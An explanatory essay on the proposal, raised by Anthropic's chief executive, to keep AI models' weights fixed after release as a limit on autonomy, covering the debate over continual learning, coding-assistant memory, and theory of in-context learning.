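# Keeping AI models' weights fixed in use as a limit on their autonomy

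## Fixed weights, learning in use, and the proposal to withhold it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in software, such as editing code or searching the web. Companies train these models before releasing them, and the numbers inside a model, called its weights, stay fixed after release. People usually get better at a job by doing it, but answering questions doesn't change a model's weights, even after a hundred million of them.

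Continual learning is researchers' term for lasting change in a system from experience during use. Many of them think its absence from the weights is a large obstacle, perhaps the largest, to general-purpose AI. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised the possibility that developers could keep AI systems safe by never adding continual learning.

### Weights, training and release

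A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It turns input into output through a network with a vast number of connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one part of the network influences activity in another. The weights start out random. During training, software runs enormous quantities of text through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. The abilities a model gains from training come from the final values of its weights.

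Developers first train a model at length on general text, then in shorter stages that refine it for particular tasks and shape how it behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, the work developers do after the initial stage. Despite its name, post-training mostly happens before release. The report also counts as post-training letting a model use more computing power when it writes an answer, which does not change the weights.

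The model a company releases is a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights at one moment. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name that a customer's software can call refers to one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic releases updated versions under new names. Older Claude models also have short aliases that move to the newest snapshot, so a customer who uses an alias can get new weights without asking for them. Anthropic may also change the software that routes requests, the safety filters, or the procedure that picks each token, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour even though the weights stay the same.

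Companies have practical reasons to stop training at release. Praise or a complaint in a chat session has no effect on the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes this as fortunate, because malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed it. Well-meaning users would do damage too, since training a network on new material tends to erase its earlier abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers get around this by mixing old material with the new, which is slow and expensive.

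### A month with a coding assistant

A model can adapt to information in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, when a programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, each work session has a context window that holds the programmer's requests, the files the assistant opens and the assistant's replies. After reading some of the project's files, the assistant follows their naming conventions. If the programmer points out once that the project uses the tool pnpm, not npm, the assistant uses pnpm for the rest of the day.

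Even the million-token window of the newer Claude models can fill up. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary and re-reads the most recently changed files from the session, up to five. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only a pointer to the file's location. The summary may omit a remark that the programmer made in passing that morning.

The next day's session begins with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, two kinds of text carry over. The programmer can write a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session. The assistant also keeps notes on the programmer's role and preferences, corrections, deadlines, and where to find information outside the project. The remark about pnpm therefore survives as a line of text. The assistant leaves out of its notes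 anything it could work out again from the code, including the structure of the program and the fixes for past bugs. So it may spend an afternoon tracing a fault from file to file, keep no note of it, and start from the beginning on the next similar fault.

By the third week the notes have grown, and Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever is less. If the index is longer than that, the assistant must shorten it or the end won't be loaded. Detail goes into separate files, which help only if the assistant opens them at the right moment. Anthropic warns that it cannot guarantee the assistant will follow the notes strictly, and that the assistant may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. A programmer who needs a rule to hold every time has to write a hook, a command that runs at a set point whatever the model does. If the programmer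 changes laptops, the assistant's notes stay on the old machine, but the instruction file moves with the project if the team shares it along with the code.

By the end of the month, the assistant has better notes but the same weights. A new human colleague would have the notes too, and would also have gained from a month of practice. But notes have the clear merit of being plain text, which is far easier to read than weights. The programmer can see exactly what the assistant has kept and delete a line that is wrong.

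### Three levels of learning

The month shows that "the model does not learn" is too simple. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts continual learning into levels by what changes. At the first level, a system accumulates information within a single session, and the effect ends with the session. At the second, the system can write to an external store and consult it in later sessions, as with the coding assistant's notes and chatbots' memory features. At the third, experience after release changes the system's own parameters, such as its weights. A product can combine the levels, and a company can run the second and third either separately for each user or centrally for everyone.

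Pacchiardi and colleagues also state the idea formally. After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, which can include past inputs and outputs, memories and weights. Its reply to an input *x* is drawn from a probability distribution, *p*(· | *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, *x*). A system that learns at any of the three levels has a state that changes, so the distribution of its replies to the same question can differ from one week to the next or from one user to another. They call a system frozen only if its state never changes, that is, if *z*<sub>s,t</sub> = *z*<sub>0,0</sub> for every turn and every session. Very few products are frozen in this sense, and Claude Code is not, although its weights are fixed.

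Amodei's suggestion would withhold only the third of these levels. He described today's agents as not learning continuously, even though they already adapt within a session and often keep notes between sessions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' third level includes changes to how the parts of an agent fit together, as well as changes to weights, and it partly includes some systems that look up documents in a growing database. Amodei's remarks concern a narrower idea, an update in use, which is a change to a released model's weights that comes from the work the model is doing. This excludes the release of a new version and one-off fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on new data) ordered by a customer. Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave both out of their main subject. With a new version or fine-tuning, somebody decides to train the model and stops when the training is done,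 whereas an update in use would happen because the agent had been working.

### What autonomy means here

Autonomy here means how long and how independently a system can pursue a task without human direction. Other writers define it by what a system is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement. Its five levels correspond to the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. By that definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every step, and a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined chore.

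Both senses matter for safety, but they call for different kinds of limit. A rule that an agent must seek approval limits what it is allowed to do, and whoever runs the agent can usually turn the rule off. Fixed weights, if they limit autonomy at all, limit what the agent is able to do. Even with every permission and no supervisor, an agent would start its hundredth day on a job with the same skills it had on the first, plus its notes.

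### Amodei's suggestion

Amodei made his remarks to the columnist Ross Douthat on Douthat's New York Times podcast, in the episode *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (2026). Douthat had asked how stable AI agents' alignment with their developers' values could be once millions of copies were working and interacting with one another, and especially once they learned more continuously.

Amodei answered that agents do not currently learn continuously, because companies deploy them with fixed weights. He said problems could still arise because so many copies encounter so many situations. But each copy is the same agent, "like it's the same person," so its alignment stays constant, which he said had made the problem easier so far. He acknowledged that learning on the job would give agents obvious advantages, and that some people consider its absence one of the most important barriers to making AI more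 humanlike. Such learning would also create a new set of alignment problems, he said.

He then doubted that continual learning was necessary at all, though he said nobody knows yet. He suggested that the way to make these systems safe may be "by not having them do continual learning." Douthat objected that this would take a law. Amodei responded by discussing international treaties and the idea of blocking one path of development while leaving the others open. He said he was still very sceptical of such agreements, but that one of this kind at least did not seem doomed from the start.

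Amodei raised this idea in conversation and hedged every part of it, and he does not appear to have made it a policy since. That November, he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), listing five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He does not name continual learning in any of them. The essay does help explain the appeal of the earlier idea, because Amodei says in it that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. A ban on one ability would let the rest of the work go on.

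His claim about constancy needs qualifying, because fixed weights guarantee only that every copy of an agent starts out the same. A copy may behave differently after a long session or after reading a month of notes, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test learning systems over time, including those that learn only from context and notes.

### How strict the limit could be

Amodei did not say how complete the ban would be, though nearly everything else about it depends on that. It could range from today's practice to no limit at all.

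| Strength of the limit | What may change a released model's weights |
|---|---|
| No change between releases | Nothing; new weights arrive only as a new model version |
| Scheduled and reviewed updates | Training on the model's recent work at set intervals, with tests before the new weights go into use |
| Small bounded updates per customer | Automatic training on one customer's work, within a small set of added weights, while the shared model stays fixed |
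| Unrestricted updates | Any experience, at any time, in any part of the model |

Anthropic's rule for its model names already amounts to the strictest setting, but it constrains less than it seems to if releases come quickly. A company that trained a new version every month, partly on the previous month's transcripts, would comply with "no change between releases" while its models learned from their work with a few weeks' delay. Scheduled updates would differ from continuous ones mainly because new weights could be reviewed before anyone depends on them. The designs that Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend include gates that control when a system may adapt, and circuit-breakers that pause its learning or roll it back.

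Bounded updates have a commercial precedent in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of trainable weights to a model that otherwise stays fixed. According to Transformer, the added weights take up about as much memory as a short phone video. Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models this way. Customers currently start this training themselves, so it counts as fine-tuning. It would become an update in use if the assistant's daily work triggered it automatically. Transformer compares the method to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but cannot turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. If that is right, the bound would limit how much an agent could learn on the job but would not prevent it from learning.

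With unrestricted updates, copies of a model would no longer be Amodei's "same person". Each would learn from different users, tasks and results, so a thousand copies of one release would become a thousand somewhat different models, unless the developer pooled their experience into one model. The copies would then stay alike, but the shared model would continue to change.

### What the idea depends on

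The proposal as Amodei stated it contains a tension. He thinks that AI may not need continual learning. If so, withholding it means giving up little and keeps alignment steady, but it does not limit autonomy, because agents will become able to work independently for long periods by other means. Withholding it limits autonomy only if agents do need it, and in that case it means giving up a lot.

The first question is whether fixed weights really are a bottleneck, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 when he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", or whether notes and long context windows make up for that lack. The second is whether the limit would last. Amodei himself said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was less difficult than it looked, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download. The third is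 how much the limit would burden users, who correct the same mistake in session after session, and researchers, whose work on learning systems a broad rule might also forbid.

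## The argument that agents must learn on the job

The best-known case for treating fixed weights as a bottleneck came from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. By his own estimate, he has spent over a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to help produce the podcast. He described the results in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Patel has elsewhere taken to mean AI that could fully automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

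### A podcaster's tools

Patel gave the models short, self-contained tasks that ought to suit them, with text as both input and output. They rewrote automatic transcripts into readable text, picked out clips to post on Twitter, and drafted essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten, which he thought impressive, but he still hired a person to do the transcripts.

The score bothered Patel less than the fact that it never rose. A model may start out better than the average person at a task, but he could not give it general feedback that improved its work from then on. He could rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, but that produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in his staff.

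In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. His video editors became very good without anyone having to design a training course for each part of the job. They noticed what the audience responded to and what excited him, and thought about how to improve their daily routine.

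Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails, the teacher refines the instructions for the student after him. He thought no one could learn the saxophone this way, however refined the instructions became.

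Patel also considered what developers can do beyond changing the prompt. In reinforcement learning, software has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. A business can fine-tune a model this way, but somebody has to build a practice environment for each subtask, which Patel's editors had not needed. A smarter model might one day turn general feedback into its own practice problems, but Patel thought this sounded very hard and did not know how well it would carry over to different kinds of work.

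He granted that models learn within a session. When he drafted an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were all bad, but its suggestions improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries of long sessions did not solve the problem for him. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work consists of text.

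Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away, even though models could do many of the component tasks. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on the podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. His test was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He thought the effects would be enormous because copies of one model could pool what each had learned, so a single system would in effect learn every job at once.

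### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the essay almost line by line in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He agreed that continual learning was unsolved and that solving it would matter a great deal, but he thought Patel had badly underrated what people could do without it. He argued that even if models stayed at roughly their 2025 level, businesses would rearrange their work around what the models do well, and the result would still be transformational.

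Mowshowitz attributed much of Patel's frustration to a "Skill Issue", gamers' slang for a player's own lack of skill. If a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of such examples and load them at the start of every session. If Claude Code kept undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code could explain why the optimisation was there. Mowshowitz did not know whether such comments worked yet, though he thought they should. He also suggested memory features, small sets of added weights (the low-rank adaptation described earlier), and periodic fine-tuning of the whole system. The last two change the weights, so he was closer to Patel than his tone implied. Both would be fine-tuning ordered by the user, though, and neither needs a model that updates itself as it works.

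The saxophone comparison seemed unfair to him. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of context and access to far more, build tools, split a job among several instances, and send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as they like. He was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. That is a slightly different task, since the language model would have produced a player rather than learned to play, but it may be good enough for somebody who only wants the music.

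Mowshowitz's most interesting point was about investment in training. Many employees do not pay for themselves for years, and an American doctor needs four years of medical school and four of residency after a college degree. Few companies have put anything like that effort into training one AI tool for one job, which made sense while better models kept arriving. Patel was therefore comparing tools he had tinkered with for a hundred hours to editors with years of schooling and practice. Mowshowitz expected the larger investment to become worthwhile, and he was inclined to bet that Patel's 2032 date was too late.

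The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned this diagnosis in a comment that appears with the Dwarkesh Podcast's text of the essay (2025). He agreed that learning on the job was very useful, and he shared Patel's doubts about mass automation without further progress. But he thought reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does, where people notice that something went well or badly and adjust, often after a single case. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He said simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the podcast tasks, but nobody sold it as an easy feature. He also thought models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. In software engineering, he said, agents in mid-2025 did worse than a human given three hours because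 they were bad at acting as agents or got confused.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, accepted most of the essay but disputed its timeline. He gave human-like continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. In his scenario it arrives messily, as developers add a round of fine-tuning on recent work every week and eventually every day.

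### A gradual version of the argument

Patel returned to the subject in December 2025, in an essay that Vasco Grilo reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2026). He pointed out that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that if they were not, AGI was not imminent.

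The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Patel himself allowed that it makes sense to teach browser use once, in training, for all copies, even if each could work it out alone. His better point was about skills too specific to one workplace to train in advance. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the difficulty. It would not be worth building one training pipeline for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, when a person can learn both from a few remarks.

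He also changed his account of how the ability would arrive. In June he had predicted a huge jump in the value of models once somebody solved continual learning, although he expected a broken early version first. Now he compared its development to that of in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which researchers have been improving since. He wrote that AI companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. That range, about 2030 to 2035, includes his earlier date of 2032. He conceded that, even with significant progress on continual learning by 2030, he expected knowledge work would still not be fully automated and he would be naming another missing ingredient.

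### The exchange with Amodei

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked when an AI system would be able to learn on the job what his video editors know after six months. Amodei thought that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for the very capable AI he expects soon, would be able to do it. It would use a computer as a person does to watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, question Patel and his staff, and go through the history of past edits. He thought the main obstacle was that models could not yet use computers reliably. He recalled that scores on one benchmark of computer use had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

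Patel replied that many of his tasks needed no computer use at all. Models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of finding clips in a transcript, but he still had no way to help them improve as he could with an employee. (The score had gone up by two points since June 2025, presumably because the models were newer. Nothing Patel told the old ones could have raised it.)

Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that users of Claude Code seldom complained that the model had not spent a year at the company. Patel thought programming was a special case, because a codebase already serves as a written memory outside the model, and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own position, reasoning that if reading the codebase gives the model what a new engineer takes six months to learn, then the model has done that learning in its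 context window.

Amodei and Patel disagreed about how much of a job is written down, or could be. Amodei's imaginary editor gets around the problem by reading the edit history and asking questions, as a sensible new hire would. But an edit history records which cuts people made and seldom why, and Patel had complained that Claude Code's summaries left out the reasons.

Patel also questioned the evidence from programming. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools while their measured output fell by about 20%. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. He estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work overall by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

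Amodei then explained more generally why he thought learning on the job may be unnecessary. Training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that alone might make it better than people at most things. Models can also learn in context, which he described as like human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He thought broad knowledge and in-context learning together might be enough for the country of geniuses, and would certainly be enough for trillions of dollars in revenue.

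He added that Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. In another interview that month, he suggested that safety might lie in never adding the ability. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, told Axios in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that his company was also exploring whether models could go on learning "out in the wild" after training.

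The one method Amodei named for meeting the forecast of a year or two was a longer context window, which would leave the weights unchanged. Patel objected that context windows had grown quickly until about 2023 and then stalled, and that users reported worse results when they filled them. Amodei called that an engineering problem, caused partly by companies offering longer contexts than they had trained for. Patel pressed him on when Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked with him for six months, and Amodei guessed one to three years. He called this a hunch, about 50/50, but was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten years.

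### Whether notes can carry a skill

Patel still held this view in August 2026, when he published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Most of the piece concerns what would follow from continual learning, such as new difficulties for regulators and higher costs for serving small customers. It opens with a new version of the saxophone analogy that better fits current agents. There is no longer a teacher, and each student has one session with the instrument, then writes notes for the next, who has never played. Patel argued that even an endless line of students could not produce a text that let the last of them play well at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

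Patel's analogy is a fair picture of an agent that keeps notes between sessions, but his students have never held a saxophone, whereas a model comes to a new job after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If the job is mostly a known skill plus local preferences, the agent is more like a professional saxophonist who reads the previous player's notes before joining the band, which works reasonably well. If the job needs a skill that training never supplied, Patel's analogy fits. The biologist's slides could belong to either case, depending on how unusual the laboratory's methods are.

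### Sutton and Javed: the world is too big

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has a more fundamental objection to fixed weights. According to Patel's summary in their September 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton holds that language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new design. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company in July 2026 to start his own laboratory, Oak Lab. He and his co-founder, his former student Khurram Javed, explained the reasoning behind it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026).

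The big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents just as complex. Everything an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation. An approximation that suits one part of the world will suit another badly, so an agent that moves into new situations has to keep adjusting. Its proponents argue that training on more data in advance does not solve this, because there will always be more to learn than the data contains. Sutton found it absurd to expect PhD-level expertise from something that stops learning once people start to use it.

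The hypothesis gives a good reason why an agent must adapt to wherever it finds itself, but some or all of that adaptation could happen in the context window. Sonya Huang of Sequoia suggested keeping shared skills in the weights and personal details in context. Javed accepted that context can do part of the work but insisted that the weights must change as well. His example was people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of the body's position. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years some learn to do so again by watching their feet, so the brain has replaced something that had held true for decades. The example is convincing evidence of how deep human learning can go, but weaker evidence of how often an office job requires such learning.

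Javed counted some existing products as continual learning, such as Cursor, a coding tool that updates the weights of its autocomplete model on data from many users at once. He considered this an inefficient way to teach a model something specific, because one user's lessons compete with everybody else's, and he wanted to teach his own copy. Updating on a single person's stream of data tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton called "totally curable" with the right algorithms. Javed added that developers could not just apply those algorithms to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

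Both men are founders of a company built on this idea. They were speaking on a venture capital firm's podcast, and Sutton mentioned that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day. Amodei sells models with fixed weights. Each man's forecast favours his own product, though that does not make his argument wrong.

### Three researchers in September 2026

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three people who train models a different question: if there is no superintelligence in 2036, what will be the most likely technical reason? Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, imagined models that excel at whatever people turn into a benchmark or a training environment but never generalise well beyond it, while continual learning stays unsolved. He thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI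 who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed with him but put more emphasis on models' poor judgment in some areas and their inability to check their own work well enough. A model can have those faults when it is first deployed, so learning on the job is not the obvious remedy for them.

Zhang Yaqi's account of the discussion for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), includes a more practical report from Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, which runs models for other companies. O'Neill said that updates drawn from a large pool of users can work, and that Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. He said that small, repeated updates for one company or one task work less well. After hundreds of them, a model trained on examples starts to lose its older general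 abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge described a similar trade-off, in which developers who keep training the same base model eventually see it stop improving and so train a new one.

This view is less optimistic than Sutton's, and it comes from people who would profit from per-customer updates if they worked well. Even so, the three expected the gap between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. If that happened, no one would have to decide to let a model learn in use. Zhang also reports that they thought all-round white-collar AI might be one or two years away, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything depends on continual learning.

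### Symptoms and remedies

Users' reports are good evidence of where agents' inability to learn on the job causes problems. Patel notices it in work that depends on taste and on preferences he has never fully written down, while Amodei hears little about it from programmers, whose work is mostly in files that an agent can read. The two reports are compatible and suggest that this inability will hurt agents much more in some jobs than in others.

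These accounts do not show whether changing the weights would help. Patel compared a model that forgets with a person who learns, and the two differ in many other ways. Mowshowitz thought saved examples would fix the podcast tasks and Greenblatt thought fine-tuning would, but neither reported testing the proposed fix on Patel's transcripts. Finding out would require running the same agent on the same jobs, once with better notes and once with updated weights.

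A sponsor's message published with the September 2026 episode offers a small later clue. In it, Patel says his team uses an agent called Grok Bot, which matches his notes to moments in the transcript, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him its best candidates for clips. Picking clips was one of the tasks he had rated five out of ten, and the agent has a text file to help with it. The message is a paid advertisement, though, and Patel still reviews the results himself and employs editors.

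## What theory says about learning with fixed weights

Amodei's case for keeping weights fixed rests on in-context learning. Theorists have proved, at least in simplified settings, that a network with fixed weights can run a real learning procedure on examples in its context window. They have not proved how much a network could learn this way over months of work. The available figures are estimates, and the best-known argument against such long-term learning, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is an intuition.

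### Gradient descent without changing a weight

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The weights stay fixed while the network computes activations, temporary numbers that depend on the text. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the earlier tokens' keys and adds up their values, counting the closest matches most.

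Suppose the context holds *N* examples of an unknown rule. Each example pairs an input *x*<sub>i</sub> with an output *y*<sub>i</sub>, and the rule is linear, so *y* = *Wx* for some *W* that the network has never seen. The usual way to find *W* is gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. It starts with a guess, measures the error, and moves the guess a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is

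*L*(*W*) = (1/2*N*) Σ ‖*Wx*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>‖²

then one step changes the guess by

Δ*W* = −(*η*/*N*) Σ (*Wx*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>) *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Starting from *W* = 0, the prediction for a new input *x* after one step is

*ŷ* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> · *x*)

Attention can compute exactly this sum. The new input serves as the query, the example inputs as keys and the example outputs as values. The layer gives the same answer as a model that has taken one training step, although its own weights have not changed.

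More layers can take more steps. Suppose the hidden rule doubles its input, the context shows that 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4, and *η* is 0.2. The first step moves the guess for the multiplier from 0 to 1, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.75, so each step halves the remaining error.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent. Linear attention omits the softmax, which rescales the attention scores so that they add up to one. They also trained small networks on many regression problems, and a one-layer network learned essentially the same weights as in the proof. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the shape of the error surface. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had worked out a parallel construction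 in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), which needs several layers for one step. In 2023 Ahn and colleagues showed that the best possible one-layer simplified transformer performs a single, improved step of gradient descent, according to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026).

These results are all about small networks and simple problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected theirs to explain only a limited part of what happens in full-size models.

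### What later theory added and corrected

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the assumption that the context contains a regression problem. They considered a standard block of a transformer, in which attention feeds into an ordinary network whose first weight matrix is *W*. Let *a* be what attention passes on for a given token when some stretch of context is missing, and let *δ* be the difference that the stretch makes. Removing the text and changing *W* by

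Δ*W* = (*Wδ*) *a*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*a*‖²

leaves the block's output exactly as it was. The proof takes one line, because multiplying the changed matrix by *a* gives *Wa* + *Wδ*, which is what the original matrix produces with the text present. This is a theorem, and it holds for any text and for ordinary attention with the softmax.

The weight change described by the theorem is limited in two ways. It has rank one, meaning that it alters how *W* acts on a single direction and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. It also differs for every token, so there is no single updated matrix that a developer could save. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to further blocks, and the change to the weights still has rank one.

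Dherin and colleagues also showed that as a prompt grows token by token, the successive changes take the form of gradient descent. They note that this is partly algebra, because any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their formula holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They derive a true training step on the examples only for linear attention with specially chosen weights. The older claim that in-context learning is gradient descent has therefore been proved only for simplified networks and is still a hypothesis for commercial ones.

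Other theorists have shown that attention can imitate additional procedures. For example, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers sorting inputs into classes. These proofs show what some setting of the weights can do, but they do not establish whether training a model on ordinary text produces that setting.

### How much experience fits in a context window

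An agent with fixed weights can learn from its work only if the record of that work, or a shorter version of it, fits in the context window. Suppose an agent takes in 30,000 tokens of experience a day. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* equates a year of speech by an active speaker, such as a teacher, with ten million tokens, or about 27,000 a day.

At 30,000 tokens a day, a million-token window like that of the newer Claude models holds about 33 days' worth. A window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days' worth, long enough for a new employee to become experienced.

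The division is exact, but the daily rate is a guess that suits a job done mainly in text. A coding agent that opens large files can use 30,000 tokens within minutes, and Patel's video editors spend their days looking at footage.

Longer context windows also require more computation and memory. Standard attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so processing *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. The model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows in proportion to *n*.

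| Window (tokens) | Experience at 30,000 tokens a day | Stored keys and values | Comparisons to read it all, relative to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 days | 0.33 terabytes | 1 |
| 15 million | 500 days | 4.9 terabytes | 225 |
| 110 million | 10 years | 36 terabytes | about 12,000 |

The storage figures are for one user and assume a model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. Developers have forms of attention that need less storage and computation, so the table shows how the standard design scales, not what any particular product requires.

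### Rereading against training in

An agent that adds 30,000 tokens a day to its record and rereads all of it every morning would read 15 million tokens on day 500. By then it would have read about 3.8 billion in total, 250 times the length of the record. Training the record into the weights would require processing only the new material each day. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, because working out the adjustments to the weights takes about twice as much as the reading. If a developer trains on each day's tokens ten times, the daily computation equals that of reading 900,000 tokens. On those assumptions, rereading takes less computation per day until day 30, and less in total until day 59.

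Several things could make that date much earlier or later. A company can save the stored keys and values overnight, so that the agent has to process only the new text each morning. But the company then has to keep terabytes per user, and the model has to read from that store for each token it writes. The old material that developers mix in to limit catastrophic forgetting could also multiply the cost of training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that companies save money by processing many customers' requests together through the same weights, and that they lose much of that saving if every customer has different weights.

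Some designs fall between the two. Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues built a model that updates some of its weights as it reads. According to *Learning Long Context at Inference*, the model's response time stayed constant as the text grew to 128,000 tokens.

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that neither method can go on forever, because a model cannot fit unlimited notes into its context and developers cannot train on every context. A theorem supports part of this argument. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe proved in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD* that a system that learns a series of tasks without forgetting any generally needs perfect memory of the past. It must also solve an NP-hard problem, meaning one for which nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The theorem is about perfect retention,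 which people manage without, but changing the weights does not remove the storage problem.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks that even an unlimited context window would not be enough for real continual learning. His example is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. It began with random weights and changed them over millions of steps of play, until it had strategies that no one had shown it. People do something similar when they spend twenty years becoming experts in a field.

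Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to imitate such a program. The transformer watches the program's moves as the program improves over a million steps of the game Breakout, and then the developer freezes the transformer's weights. Byrnes accepts that the transformer could play about as well as anything it had watched. But he denies that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies it had never seen, as the program would.

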